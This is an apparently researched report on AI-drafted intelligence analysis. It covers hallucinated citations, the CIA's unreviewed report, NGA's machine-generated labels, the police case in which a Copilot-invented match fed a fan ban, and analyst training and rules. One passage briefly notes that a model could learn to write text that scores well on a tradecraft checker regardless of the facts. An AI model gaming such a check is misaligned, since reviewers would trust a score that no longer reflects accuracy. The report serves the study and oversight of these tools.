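Models invent less when they search documents before answering, but the real sources they cite may not support what they write. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues found that citations fully supported only about half the sentences written by four AI search engines. In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists checked about 3,000 answers about the news from four AI assistants and found serious sourcing problems in 31%. Both studies tested consumer products, and models have improved since, so an agency's own system probably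 does better. Intelligence agencies don't appear to have published a comparable figure.

Drafts also vary from one run to the next, because models usually choose among likely words partly at random. If an analyst asked the same question ten times, seven drafts might call an attack likely and three unlikely, but an analyst who asks once sees only a single confident answer. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used this variation to test a model's answers. They asked the same question several times, grouped the answers by meaning, and treated widely differing answers as a warning. Their method catches made-up facts that change from one answer to the next, but not an error that the model repeats.

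A draft's effect on the question itself is the hardest to notice. If the analyst asks when an army will attack, she will get a draft about timing, and the possibility that the army is only holding an exercise may never come up. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society, some of them with a writing assistant that favoured one side. People with the biased assistant argued for its side more often, and their answers to a later survey leaned the same way. As with a score, it helps if the analyst first writes down her own answer and the other possibilities she wants the draft to consider.

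### Checking one sentence

Suppose a model has drafted this sentence about the army in the earlier example: "Northern Command cancelled all leave on 3 May, according to two sources, and will very likely attack within a month." The sentence cites two reports.

The analyst opens both reports. In the first, an agent reports that officers' leave stops on 3 May but doesn't mention other soldiers. The second is an allied service's summary, and a line at the bottom shows that it came from the same agent. So "all leave" is wrong, and both reports rely on one source. Neither report mentions an attack within a month.

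Next she considers how reliable the agent is. Many Western agencies grade a source from A to F and the information from 1 to 6. The agent is a clerk who typed the order and has usually been right, so she gives the source a B and the information a 2, meaning "probably true". The model had left out the agent's job, which was the best reason to believe the report.

The analyst then looks for other explanations, such as a spring exercise, since Northern Command also cancelled officers' leave before three of its last four. She searches the raw reports for ammunition deliveries and field hospitals, because she can't find what the model omitted by rereading the draft.

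US analytic standards define "very likely" as 80% to 95%. The analyst thinks that at the current level of tension, an attack has about a 5% chance in any month. She estimates that the army would cancel leave in 90% of months when it was about to attack and 30% of other months. Bayes' rule then gives:

chance of attack = (0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 14%

Under the standards, this is "very unlikely". She rewrites the sentence: "Northern Command is very unlikely to attack in the next month. It cancelled officers' leave on 3 May, according to one usually reliable source, but it has also done this before most of its recent exercises." She adds that her confidence is low because so much depends on one source.

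Finally, she documents the machine's contribution by logging her question, the model's version, the reports it retrieved, its original sentence and her changes. The log should also show which reports she opened, because opening them distinguishes checking a draft from approving it.

All this might take 25 minutes. Checking a draft of 40 such sentences would take nearly 17 hours, possibly longer than writing the assessment from scratch. In practice she would check the main conclusions fully and sample the rest. But if two of the 40 sentences contain invented facts and she checks ten at random, she has a 56% chance of missing both.

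### The CIA's report and its AI coworkers

The public knows very little about the CIA's first machine-generated report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written with no human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* relays a Politico account that calls it fully autonomous. Defense One reports only that the agency used AI to generate it. None of them identifies the report's subject or readers, or describes what happened before it went out.

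There was a human in the loop if an officer had to approve the report before anyone else could read it, even if the officer wrote none of it.

The CIA plans to give its analysts "AI coworkers". According to Defense One, Deputy Director Michael Ellis said that these will help "draft key judgments", edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards, but won't do analysts' thinking for them. Semafor reports that he expects them in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Humans would still be part of the process.

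Key judgements are the short conclusions at the top of an assessment, and a busy official may read nothing else. Drafting them is hard to separate from thinking. An analyst who has already reached a conclusion can use the machine's wording to express it better, but one who hasn't may adopt the machine's conclusion along with its wording. The finished page would look the same either way. If the machine that writes a draft also compares it with the standards, it may miss its own mistakes.

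Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. If an officer managed eight agents, and each produced one draft a day containing 60 claims, spending one minute checking each claim would take eight hours. The officer would have to trust most of the work, and the agency would need some other way to find errors, such as having colleagues check a random sample in depth.

In mid-2026, CIA Director John Ratcliffe defended adopting AI quickly. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, quotes him as saying that the agency can't wait for a risk-free approach, because none exists. He is right that none exists, but the agency can correct its course only if it learns about its errors, and an invented fact in a secret assessment may go unnoticed for years.

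### A label for products no human has touched

NGA, the US agency for satellite and aerial imagery, sends out some products that nobody has reviewed. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, each has a border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT". The label also shows which steps a machine did, for example whether it interpreted the image or only distributed the product. Software fills in these details.

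Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said that commanders, the defence secretary and the president should know when a product is machine-generated so that they can assess the risk and perhaps ask further questions. Labelling the product is more honest than presenting it as an analyst's work. But no human reviews an entirely machine-generated product before delivery, so the reader has to check it.

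Readers have little ability to check machine-written analysis themselves. A president who sees a count of missile launchers labeled as machine-written can't recount them. The president can ask for an analyst to look at the image, but by then the number has already made an impression. A published error rate for each type of product would help readers more than the label alone, and NGA could calculate it by having analysts re-examine a random sample.

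Whitworth accepted that a person may need to double-check the model in targeting, warning and navigation safety, and spoke of models "humble enough" to accept such checks. It would be safer for NGA to require a check on every product in those areas, because a model may assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

A label also works only while it stays attached. If an analyst copies the number of launchers into a briefing without the border that labels it, the next reader will probably assume that a person counted the launchers.

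### The football match that never happened

In November 2025 the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv played Aston Villa in Birmingham without its supporters. The city's safety advisory group, which advises the council on events, had excluded them on the recommendation of West Midlands Police. The force's written case cited a match that had never taken place.

Guildford (2026), then the force's chief constable, described in a letter to Parliament how the match got there. On 5 September the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to find out when Maccabi had last played in Britain. The silver commander, who was in charge of tactics, received the result by email that day and put it in his plan. The intelligence manager presented it to a meeting of senior officers on 17 September, and it appeared in the document for the advisory group dated 23 October.

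The sentence gave a date, 9 November 2023, and an opponent, West Ham United. West Ham did play that evening, but against the Greek club Olympiacos. Anyone who checked West Ham's fixture list would have found the mistake within a minute.

Several people could have caught the error during those seven weeks. If four reviewers each had an even chance of spotting an error independently, only one error in 16 would get past them all. More get through when each reviewer assumes that somebody earlier has checked. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, found in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that the force also bypassed some of its own checks. Some material never went through its intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the force's report.

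The invented match alone doesn't explain why the fans were banned, because the advisory group decided on the ban on 16 October, after oral briefings that didn't mention the match. The written report came eight days later, when the group met again for what its chair called "a wholly fresh consideration" and kept the ban. Still, Cooke points out that the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban.

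AI may have played a larger part than Cooke knew in January. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports confidential evidence that some key claims about disorder in Amsterdam, where Maccabi had played Ajax in November 2024, also came from Copilot. The force's letter to the group's chair on 10 October, six days before the decision, included some AI material.

Senior officers didn't know where the match had come from. Guildford told MPs in December that it came from "social media scraping", and in January that the force did not use AI. He learned about Copilot three days after the January hearing. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he hadn't meant to mislead it, but criticised his lack of curiosity. If the report had listed a source for each claim, he could have found the match's origin before the first hearing.

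The JC, a British Jewish newspaper, reports that an ethics panel had already asked the force on 17 September whether officers would receive training in Copilot. An assistant chief constable replied that there was a policy on permitted uses, that training was still being planned, and that training all officers would be very expensive. The committee's chair told the Commons that the force had been considering AI but had not authorised it at that stage, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes debates.

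Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026) reports that the force's use of Copilot was still suspended in March. In August the IOPC, the police watchdog for England and Wales, announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has not yet made any findings.

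### Copilot's error and the force's bias

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report and attributed only the invented match to Copilot. The other seven concerned Amsterdam, including these four:

| Police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group |
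| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

All seven errors made the disorder seem worse or put more of the blame on Maccabi fans. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be one in 128. That figure is only a rough guide, because Cooke didn't list every error and some may share an origin. But the pattern supports his conclusion that confirmation bias affected the force's case.

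The force had also assessed the official Dutch reports, which correctly recorded that the person in the canal was a Maccabi fan. It had intelligence that some people in Birmingham were planning to "arm themselves" against the visitors, but its case concentrated on the danger from the visitors. Guildford later said the figure of 5,000 officers was a "professional assumption".

A correct answer from Copilot about Maccabi's last match in Britain would barely have changed the argument for a ban, because the false sentence about West Ham gave no evidence of disorder. The sentence matters because it was so easy to disprove, which shows how little checking the rest of the report received. The Amsterdam claims did more to support the ban, and if some of them also came from Copilot, the force accepted them over better evidence it already had.

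Bias can enter through the query as well. Someone who asks an AI assistant for examples of violence by a club's fans will get them, but may not ask how many matches passed without violence. An agency that stores the exact wording of each query can check later for this bias.

The advisory group was the last human check. On 9 October its chair asked for a clearer rationale, and the reply contained several of the exaggerations. The committee faults the group for not challenging the police more, since the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. Cooke is more sympathetic to the group and thinks the force's emphasis left it little or no choice. Both may be right, but it was also a problem that the police had stated a preference before looking for material to justify it, so each request for better evidence produced a more one-sided account.

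None of this proves that the ban was wrong. Cooke accepted that the match was high-risk and found no evidence that antisemitism had motivated the police. The police might have been able to defend a ban with accurate information, but they never made that case.

### Fitting analytic standards to AI

Analytic standards are an agency's rules for sourcing, uncertainty and argument in finished assessments. The US directive's nine tradecraft standards include describing the quality of sources, explaining uncertainty, separating information from the analyst's own judgements and considering alternatives. Since at least 2024, writers on intelligence have proposed adapting these rules to AI.

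The rule about separating information from judgement is the hardest to apply to a model's draft. A sentence in the draft may come from a cited report or the model's training data, or it may be invented, and the analyst can't tell which by reading it. She could delete any factual claim whose source nobody can open, which would be strict but workable. This would remove some true background along with the inventions, but she can restore the background once she finds a source for it.

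One proposal is to mark which parts of an assessment came from AI and to keep the prompts. Keeping the prompts takes little effort and would have helped in Birmingham. Marking the text is less useful, because after six rounds of editing nobody can tell whether a person or the AI wrote a given sentence. If most assessments soon involve AI, readers will also learn nothing from a general notice that it was used. They would learn more from a note that an analyst had read the source behind each main conclusion.

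Another proposal is to require devil's advocates and structured techniques to keep human reasoning central. Tests of one such technique, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), give little reason to expect that this would make conclusions more accurate. A devil's advocate could still help with framing if they start from the original question and haven't read the draft.

Some have also called for audits of cases in which AI contributed to a mistake. These audits are worth doing, along with random checks for false claims that happened to do no harm.

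A larger problem is that the standards mostly concern how an assessment is argued and presented. The sentence about West Ham was false even though it was clear, specific and dated. Accuracy is one of the nine standards, but often nobody can judge it until much later. People also disagree about whether a text meets the standards. In 2019 Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues had 15 trained raters score 64 reports on hypothetical problems against criteria based on the directive. Individual raters were unreliable, and the researchers recommended using at least three for each report.

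Software that checks drafts against tradecraft standards would probably be more consistent than a tired supervisor. It would be most useful for narrow questions, such as whether a report supports the sentence that cites it, because a person can check the answer in seconds. An overall tradecraft score would be much less useful, because a model can learn to write text that scores well regardless of the facts.

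### Machines that help with the reasoning

Language models can also carry out steps of a structured technique. A model can list a dozen explanations for an army's movements in seconds, including some that a tired analyst would forget. But analysts who all consult the same model may end up with the same list. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, people who received story ideas from an AI wrote stories that readers rated more highly, but the stories were more alike. Analysts can reduce this risk and still benefit from the model by writing their own lists before consulting it.

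A model can also fill in an ACH matrix. Six hypotheses and 200 reports require 1,200 ratings, which would take an analyst ten hours at 30 seconds each. Few people would still be applying the scale consistently by the end.

A model's verdict may also depend on the order in which it sees the options. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two answers was better, then swapped the answers and asked again. It gave the same verdict both times in only about 65% of cases. That figure is out of date, because today's models are far more capable, but the test is still useful. An agency could run the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) matrix five times, shuffling the hypotheses each time and hiding which one the analyst favours, to see whether the ranking changes. A stable ranking could still be wrong, since ACH ignores the base rate. There seems to be no large published trial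 of whether working analysts reach better conclusions when a language model runs ACH for them.

In CISpaces, a tool that came out of research for the British and American militaries, the software does less. The analyst draws a map in which boxes hold claims and arrows show which claims support or contradict others. For common kinds of argument, the software suggests questions to check, such as whether a witness was in a position to know what he reported. It then works out which claims can be accepted together. If the analyst adds evidence that the clerk was abroad on 3 May, the map shows which conclusions lose their support because they depend only on his report.

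A map of the claims makes the reasoning easier to inspect than a model's prose does, and the software can't add facts of its own when it works out which claims are compatible. But it takes more effort, because someone has to draw the map. In an evaluation that Alice Toniolo and colleagues published in 2023, experts were broadly favourable. Expert opinion is good evidence that a tool is usable, but not that its users are right more often.

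IARPA, which paid for the forecasting trial with 1,085 people, has also funded more direct tests of reasoning software. Under an earlier programme called CREATE, one team built BARD, which helps groups combine their evidence in a network of probabilities. In a 2020 experiment, groups using BARD solved invented intelligence problems better than individuals using ordinary office software. The groups had teamwork as well as the tool, so the result doesn't show how much the software contributed.

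IARPA's later programme, REASON (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online), reverses the usual order of work by having the analyst write the draft and the software comment on it, much as a grammar checker does. The software might point out a report she overlooked or a conclusion that doesn't follow from her evidence. IARPA has described these aims publicly, but there don't appear to be published results on whether the comments improve analysts' reports.

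Even so, this design should reduce the risk of automation bias, because the analyst frames the question and reaches her own view before the machine contributes anything. The software's mistakes also do less harm. If six of its ten comments are useless, she loses a few minutes, whereas a false sentence in a machine-written draft reaches the reader unless she catches it. She can still accept a bad comment, though. She also has to write the draft herself, so an agency that mainly wants to save time may prefer the CIA's AI coworkers.

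### When a second model checks the first

Agencies short of reviewers may use another model to check the draft. This helps, but two models are much less independent than they look, because they were trained on much of the same text with similar methods. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

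Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions wrong, and each question has three wrong answers. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about ten questions and give the same wrong answer on about three. About 0.4% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. Now suppose they are both wrong on 50 questions and give the same wrong answer on 30 of them. They would agree on 880 answers, and 3.4% of those would be wrong. That is still much lower than one model's 10% error rate, but about eight times what the agency would expect if it assumed the errors were independent.

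Models may also overrate text that resembles their own. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made errors similar to their own. Using a different company's model reduces this bias but does not remove it.

A second model is most useful for checking a draft when it has different information from the model that wrote it. An agency can give the second model the draft and the cited reports and have it look for claims that the reports don't support, rather than ask whether the draft seems right. The agency can also give the model only the original question and the raw reports, then have an analyst investigate any differences between its answer and the draft. For the match against West Ham, a person or a model could have made an independent check by looking at the club's fixture list.

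## What training changes in analysts' judgement

An analyst can catch an invented football match by looking at a fixture list, but only if they think to check. Training is one way to make checking more likely. A course can teach analysts to resist their own biases, to reason with probabilities, to understand how a tool fails, or to catch its errors through practice with feedback. Researchers have tested bias and probability training fairly well, but have done much less work on the other two kinds, which are closer to what analysts do when they supervise a tool.

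### Training against bias

Many tests of confirmation bias use a card puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. In a version with ships, each of four cards has a type of ship on one side and whether the software marked it on the other. The visible sides read "warship", "ferry", "marked" and "unmarked". To find out whether the software marks every warship, people typically turn over "warship" and "marked". The right choice is "warship" and "unmarked", because only those cards could reveal a warship that the software missed. Analysts who check only the software's alerts make the same mistake of not looking for ships it missed.

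IARPA paid for a computer game that trains people to avoid three biases. Players look for a missing neighbour and make decisions that tend to bring out these biases. After each level, players see how biased their choices were and get more practice problems. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared the game with a video that explained the same biases but gave no feedback. Among the 243 volunteers in Pittsburgh who finished the first session, bias scores fell by 46% right after the game and by 19% right after the video. Two months later, scores were still 35% below their starting level for the game and 20% below for the video.

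Every volunteer received some training and took similar tests repeatedly, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Practice can't explain why the game worked better than the video, because the researchers assigned people to one or the other at random. Feedback probably helped, but the game also took about twice as long. The video taught people to recognise the biases and tell them apart better than the game did, at least at first, but it reduced the biases less, so being able to name a bias is evidently not enough to resist it.

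Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether the debiasing game affected a decision with no apparent connection to it. As part of a normal course, 290 graduate business students in Paris decided whether a racing team should compete on a cold day. The engine was almost certain to fail in the cold, but students could see this clearly only if they compared a graph of races with engine failures to a graph of races without them. Of the students who had not yet played the game, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of those who had.

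That is a drop of 13 percentage points, or 19%. The abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* on the journal's website also gives 19%, which matches the raw shares, but the article's text and a later summary by Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti (2024), in *Rewiring decision-making*, give 29%.

Students chose their own training dates, so better decision-makers might have signed up earlier. This is less likely because the result held among the 50 students who played within a day of the case. The game might also have simply made students more cautious, and caution was the right choice in this case. Sellier and colleagues found that lower confidence didn't explain the result, but a second case in which the bold choice was right would be a better test. Even after training, most students still made the wrong choice, which was to race.

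The study whose participants most resemble working analysts is *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025). Its 71 analysts had helped a European government assess dangers such as floods, pandemics and war. In about 40 minutes of training, they heard a 15-minute lecture on bias and then worked through the racing case as a group. The 56 analysts with usable answers showed less confirmation bias afterwards, as did 116 students. The analysts were less biased than the students to begin with, even on questions unrelated to risk.

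The researchers tested everyone just before and just after the training, and had no untrained group for comparison. Half of each group took the two question sets in the opposite order, so an easier second test can't explain any improvement, but practice could. Even after training, the analysts gave biased answers to more than a third of the items on average.

Analysts also thought they were less biased than the average person, both before and after the session, and their self-assessments had no measurable connection with their scores. An agency that offers this training only to volunteers may therefore miss many of the people who need it.

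None of these experiments had people review a tool's output. An analyst who has learned to look for contrary evidence might also look for it when software labels a ship as a warship, or she might apply the lesson only to her own ideas.

### Reasoning with probabilities

Most alerts for a rare target are false, as the airport example showed, but people find this hard to see from percentages. David Eddy told 100 doctors that 1% of women screened have breast cancer, and that a test flags 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. When he asked how likely a woman who tested positive was to have cancer, 95 of the doctors gave answers roughly ten times too high.

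The problem is easier with counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and the test flags 8 of them. It also flags 95 of the other 990. So 8 of the 103 women with a positive result have cancer, or just under 8%.

Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, taught this method to 43 trainees at Canada's military intelligence school. Before and after the lesson, the trainees estimated the chance that each of eight people belonged to group A and the chance that they belonged to group B, then chose a group. The share of trainees who always chose the group they had rated more likely rose from 53% to 83%. The two probabilities for each person should add up to 100%, and the average total rose from 91% to 99%.

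This experiment had no comparison group, and the second test came straight after the lesson. The two groups in the test problems were always the same size, so the results don't show whether trainees learned to allow for a low base rate, the skill an analyst reviewing alerts for smugglers most needs.

The evidence that the method lasts is better. In 2001, Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer found that people who learned with diagrams of counts generally did as well after five weeks or three months as they had at first, while people who learned the formula usually forgot much of it. Some Canadian intelligence courses have since adopted Mandel's lesson.

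The strongest evidence for any of this training comes from forecasting tournaments that IARPA sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, randomly assigned volunteers to either no training or less than an hour of it. The volunteers then forecast events that US intelligence agencies considered relevant to national security, such as whether Russia would test a missile by a certain date. Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 12% better, depending on the year.

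In the best year, the average scores were 0.34 with training and 0.39 without, on a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2. For a yes-or-no question, that is like giving the correct answer a probability of 59% instead of 56%. The gain is small for any one question, but it lasted for months and the training took each person less than an hour. Chang and colleagues counted only people who forecast on more than 30 questions in a year, which could have made the training look more effective than it was if it led less committed people to drop out.

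One of the main lessons was to start from a comparison class, meaning a set of similar cases that gives a base rate. For Iraq in 2003, this might have been the 18 countries of the Middle East, three of which (about 17%) had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Analysts had good reasons to estimate a higher probability, since Iraq had used chemical weapons before. But Chang and colleagues found no record that the analysts had considered a base rate like this, which might have made them less certain.

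Forecasts that cited a comparison class were the most accurate, though forecasters may have cited one mainly when the question was easy. Citing principles from the political part of the course, such as knowing the main players and their preferences, wasn't associated with better forecasts overall.

In the first year, some volunteers took a different course modelled on the training that intelligence agencies already used. It taught them to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, and it improved their scores by 11%, compared with 10% for the probability course. This result is more encouraging than those from the experiments on ACH training, though the agency-style course also covered how to make probabilities add up.

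Volunteers with experience from an earlier year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. In most years, forecasters who updated their answers more often did better. Trained forecasters updated more in some years, which explains part of their advantage.

These volunteers were not a sample of working analysts, and about two-thirds had graduate education. A 10% improvement won't put an ordinary analyst ahead of the best forecasting software on public questions, but it could still help on questions that depend on secret reports, and when her forecast is averaged with the tool's.

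### Learning how a tool fails

An all-source analyst combines agents' reports, intercepts, imagery and public information, so she is likely to use the output of many tools she didn't build. Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, argues that every such analyst needs basic AI literacy, defined as the ability to choose tools and judge their output without necessarily learning to build or operate them. Courses for developers may not teach this, because they often concentrate on technique and neglect other explanations for a result.

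Ellison bases the argument on a distinction between AI-facilitated and AI-generated output. AI-facilitated output comes from work that analysts could do themselves with enough time, such as counting ships in 10,000 photographs. An analyst can check it by counting the ships in a sample of the photographs, so Ellison thinks little extra training is necessary. AI-generated output, such as a forecast drawn from millions of financial transactions, rests on patterns that people probably couldn't find alone. Nobody can redo that work by hand, so analysts need much more training to judge it.

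Suppose a tool gives a 12% chance of a coup in a certain country within three months. Ellison would have the analyst ask three sets of questions:

- Was the tool built to answer this question, or was it built to predict something else, such as protests?
- Did the data it learned from include countries like this one?
- What does the 12% represent? It might mean that 12 in 100 similar cases ended in a coup, or it might only be a score for ranking countries.

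These are good questions, but analysts can't learn the answers from a course. If the developer won't say what data the tool was trained on, a well-trained analyst will know only that she should be suspicious of the tool.

The distinction also fits machine-written drafts badly. Under Ellison's definition most are AI-facilitated, because an analyst could have written them, although people usually call them AI-generated. That classification works well for a single fact, such as the invented football match, but an analyst can't redo a sample of a long draft as easily as she can recount some ships. Analysts therefore probably need more training for drafts than Ellison's scheme implies.

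Ellison argues for training but doesn't test it, and agencies are going ahead without that evidence. NGA created a course called GEOINT Responsible AI Training (GREAT) for people who build or use AI that analyses imagery and maps. NGA says the course teaches them to assess risk and responsibility. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new training to help personnel adopt AI responsibly* reports that Anna Rubinstein, the agency's first chief of responsible AI, led the work. NGA held pilot classes in spring 2024 and asks everyone who takes the certification to sign a pledge to develop or use AI responsibly.

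*Want to join NGA?* (Novelly, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) wanted recruits to already have AI skills and was giving existing staff new training. That training also covers data management, according to *Rear Adm. Michael Baker* (Edwards, 2026). *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is preparing a required course that one official calls "very basic".

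There don't appear to be published results on whether people who take these courses catch more wrong outputs. Two studies described earlier give reason to doubt that they do. In the aircraft experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, people who knew a little about AI followed advice more often than people who knew least, and a very basic course may bring analysts only to that level. The doctors in Pakistan had taken 20 hours of AI training, yet flawed advice still lowered their scores. Neither study settles the question, because neither compared people who had taken a course with similar people who hadn't.

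A course can also make analysts too suspicious. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. If a course mainly taught analysts to distrust the tool, they might reject some of its 900 correct answers.

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected, out of 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Right outputs spoiled, out of 900 | 36 | 72 |
| Correct final answers, out of 1,000 | 904 | 888 |

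After the course, the analysts catch 50% more errors, but fewer of their final answers are correct than before, and fewer than the 900 the tool gets right on its own. An agency that measured only the errors caught would call the course a success.

Agencies could test their courses at little cost. If a course has more applicants than places, the agency can draw lots to decide who goes first. A few months later, the analysts who took the course and those still waiting would review the same outputs, some of which the agency knows to be wrong. The agency would then count how many wrong outputs each group corrected and how many correct ones it changed to wrong ones.

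### Practising on a tool's errors

A few experiments have tested training people to catch automation's mistakes, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms. In 2000 Linda Skitka and colleagues had people do a simulated flying task with an automated aid. Training about automation bias made them less likely to follow the aid's wrong instructions, but no better at noticing problems it had failed to report. Working in pairs didn't help with either.

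For an analyst, this would mean rejecting more false alerts but still missing a submarine that the software overlooked. Practice sets should therefore include images in which the software marked nothing but should have marked something.

People seem to check automated advice more carefully after experiencing its errors than after only hearing about them. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues gave 24 people an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated control system. Some of them saw the aid make a few wrong diagnoses during training. They later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others did, though they were still at risk of accepting a wrong diagnosis. The experiment was too small to give a reliable estimate of the size of the benefit.

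Practice at work can be much less effective than practice in a laboratory. Many employers send staff fake phishing emails and give a short lesson to anyone who clicks, which closely resembles planting errors in an analyst's queue. In 2025 Grant Ho and colleagues reported on an eight-month trial with about 19,500 employees of a Californian health system. Trained employees had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than that of untrained employees, and many people shown the lesson closed it almost immediately. Analysts who review outputs for a living would probably pay more attention, but an agency shouldn't assume that they learn from feedback just because they receive it.

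Practice can also become too predictable. In 2013 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 18 airline pilots through emergencies in a simulator. The pilots responded well when an emergency came in the form they knew from training, but many struggled when the same emergency came unexpectedly. Similarly, analysts who know that test errors arrive on the first Monday of the month may learn to check carefully only on that day.

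### When software does the junior work

Training can add skills while daily work with software takes others away. Junior analysts learn partly by doing the searching and drafting that agencies most want to automate. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how automation affects intelligence analysts' skills, but researchers have studied this in other professions.

Pilots lose some skills faster than others. In 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. An analyst's work consists almost entirely of mental tasks like these, so analysts' skills may fade more easily than the skill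 of flying by hand.

Doctors may lose skill within months of starting to work with AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28% of patients before it was introduced and in 22% afterwards. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the difference. Still, the doctors were experienced, and like imagery analysts, they had to spot small things in images.

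Office workers may not notice the loss. In 2023, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues described a company that had stopped using software that automated part of its accounting. The accountants and their managers found out how much of their understanding of the work they had lost only after the software was gone.

New analysts risk never acquiring the skill. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported an experiment in which 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those who had an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. People who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who just had it write the code.

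Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found a similar result among nearly 1,000 secondary school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved more of the practice problems, but later scored 17% worse in an exam without it than students who had never used one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. An agency could set up its tools the same way for new analysts, so that the software points them to reports worth reading but leaves them to work out what the reports mean.

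The skills worth protecting are the ones reviewers use to catch the software's mistakes. Some other skills can be lost without harm, such as developing film, which imagery analysts no longer need to do.

Working some questions without the tool, as suggested earlier for new analysts, could help experienced ones too. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. If software doubles an analyst's output, working without it one day in ten would reduce her output by only 5%. Managers may still cancel those days when work is urgent, so the agency would have to treat them as part of the job.

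New analysts would get faster feedback from old cases than from current ones. An instructor could give them the raw reports from before ten past military build-ups, with the names changed, and have them judge which build-ups ended in an attack. They would learn the results that afternoon instead of months later. The set should contain about the same proportion of false alarms as real life, or analysts will learn to expect attacks too often. Several short sessions would probably work better than one long one because people generally learn more from practice spread over time, as Mandel notes.

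An agency also needs to know whether its analysts' skills are declining. It could test them every year on a set of cases without software and compare the scores, but it needs to run the first test before it introduces the tool. If its analysts already use AI every day, their skills may have declined somewhat before the first test.

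## What laws and agency rules require of the human reviewer

Rules on human review can require a reviewer to be present, understand the tool, be able to refuse its output and record her reasons. An agency can comply with most of these rules while barely training its reviewers. None of the main American, European or British rules sets a minimum share of the tool's mistakes that a reviewer must catch. Several of them changed in 2026, mostly by becoming looser or taking effect later.

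### United States

The oldest of the American rules, *Analytic Standards* (2015), covers finished assessments. This directive, also known as ICD 203, comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. ODNI last approved its analytic standards in June 2023, according to its page *IC Analytic Standards*. The directive requires analysts to describe the quality of the data and methods behind their judgements. A prediction tool is one of those methods, although the directive doesn't mention AI. Each agency must also check its reports against the standards and train its analysts in them every year.

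The standards apply to analytic products, so they may not cover an alert that goes straight from an analyst's screen to a border officer. They also exclude purely law enforcement information, which leaves out most crime analysts.

ODNI published six ethics principles for AI in 2020, including "human-centered development and use". MeriTalk's *ODNI Released AI Principles, Framework for IC* describes them as general norms that don't override any law. They still carry some legal weight because a statute requires ODNI's AI policies to follow its ethics guidance, according to PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*. But they are too general to establish whether an analyst must open a file before approving an alert.

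The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (October 2024) set the most demanding American rules. It presumed a tool to be high-impact if, for example, the tool significantly influenced whether officials classed someone as a suspected terrorist in a way that could affect the person's liberty or entry to the country. An agency using such a tool had to test it in realistic conditions, make clear which people were accountable, and work to reduce automation bias. It also had to train and assess the tool's operators, including on how the tool was likely to fail. An agency could waive these requirements for a year at a time if they seriously impeded critical operations.

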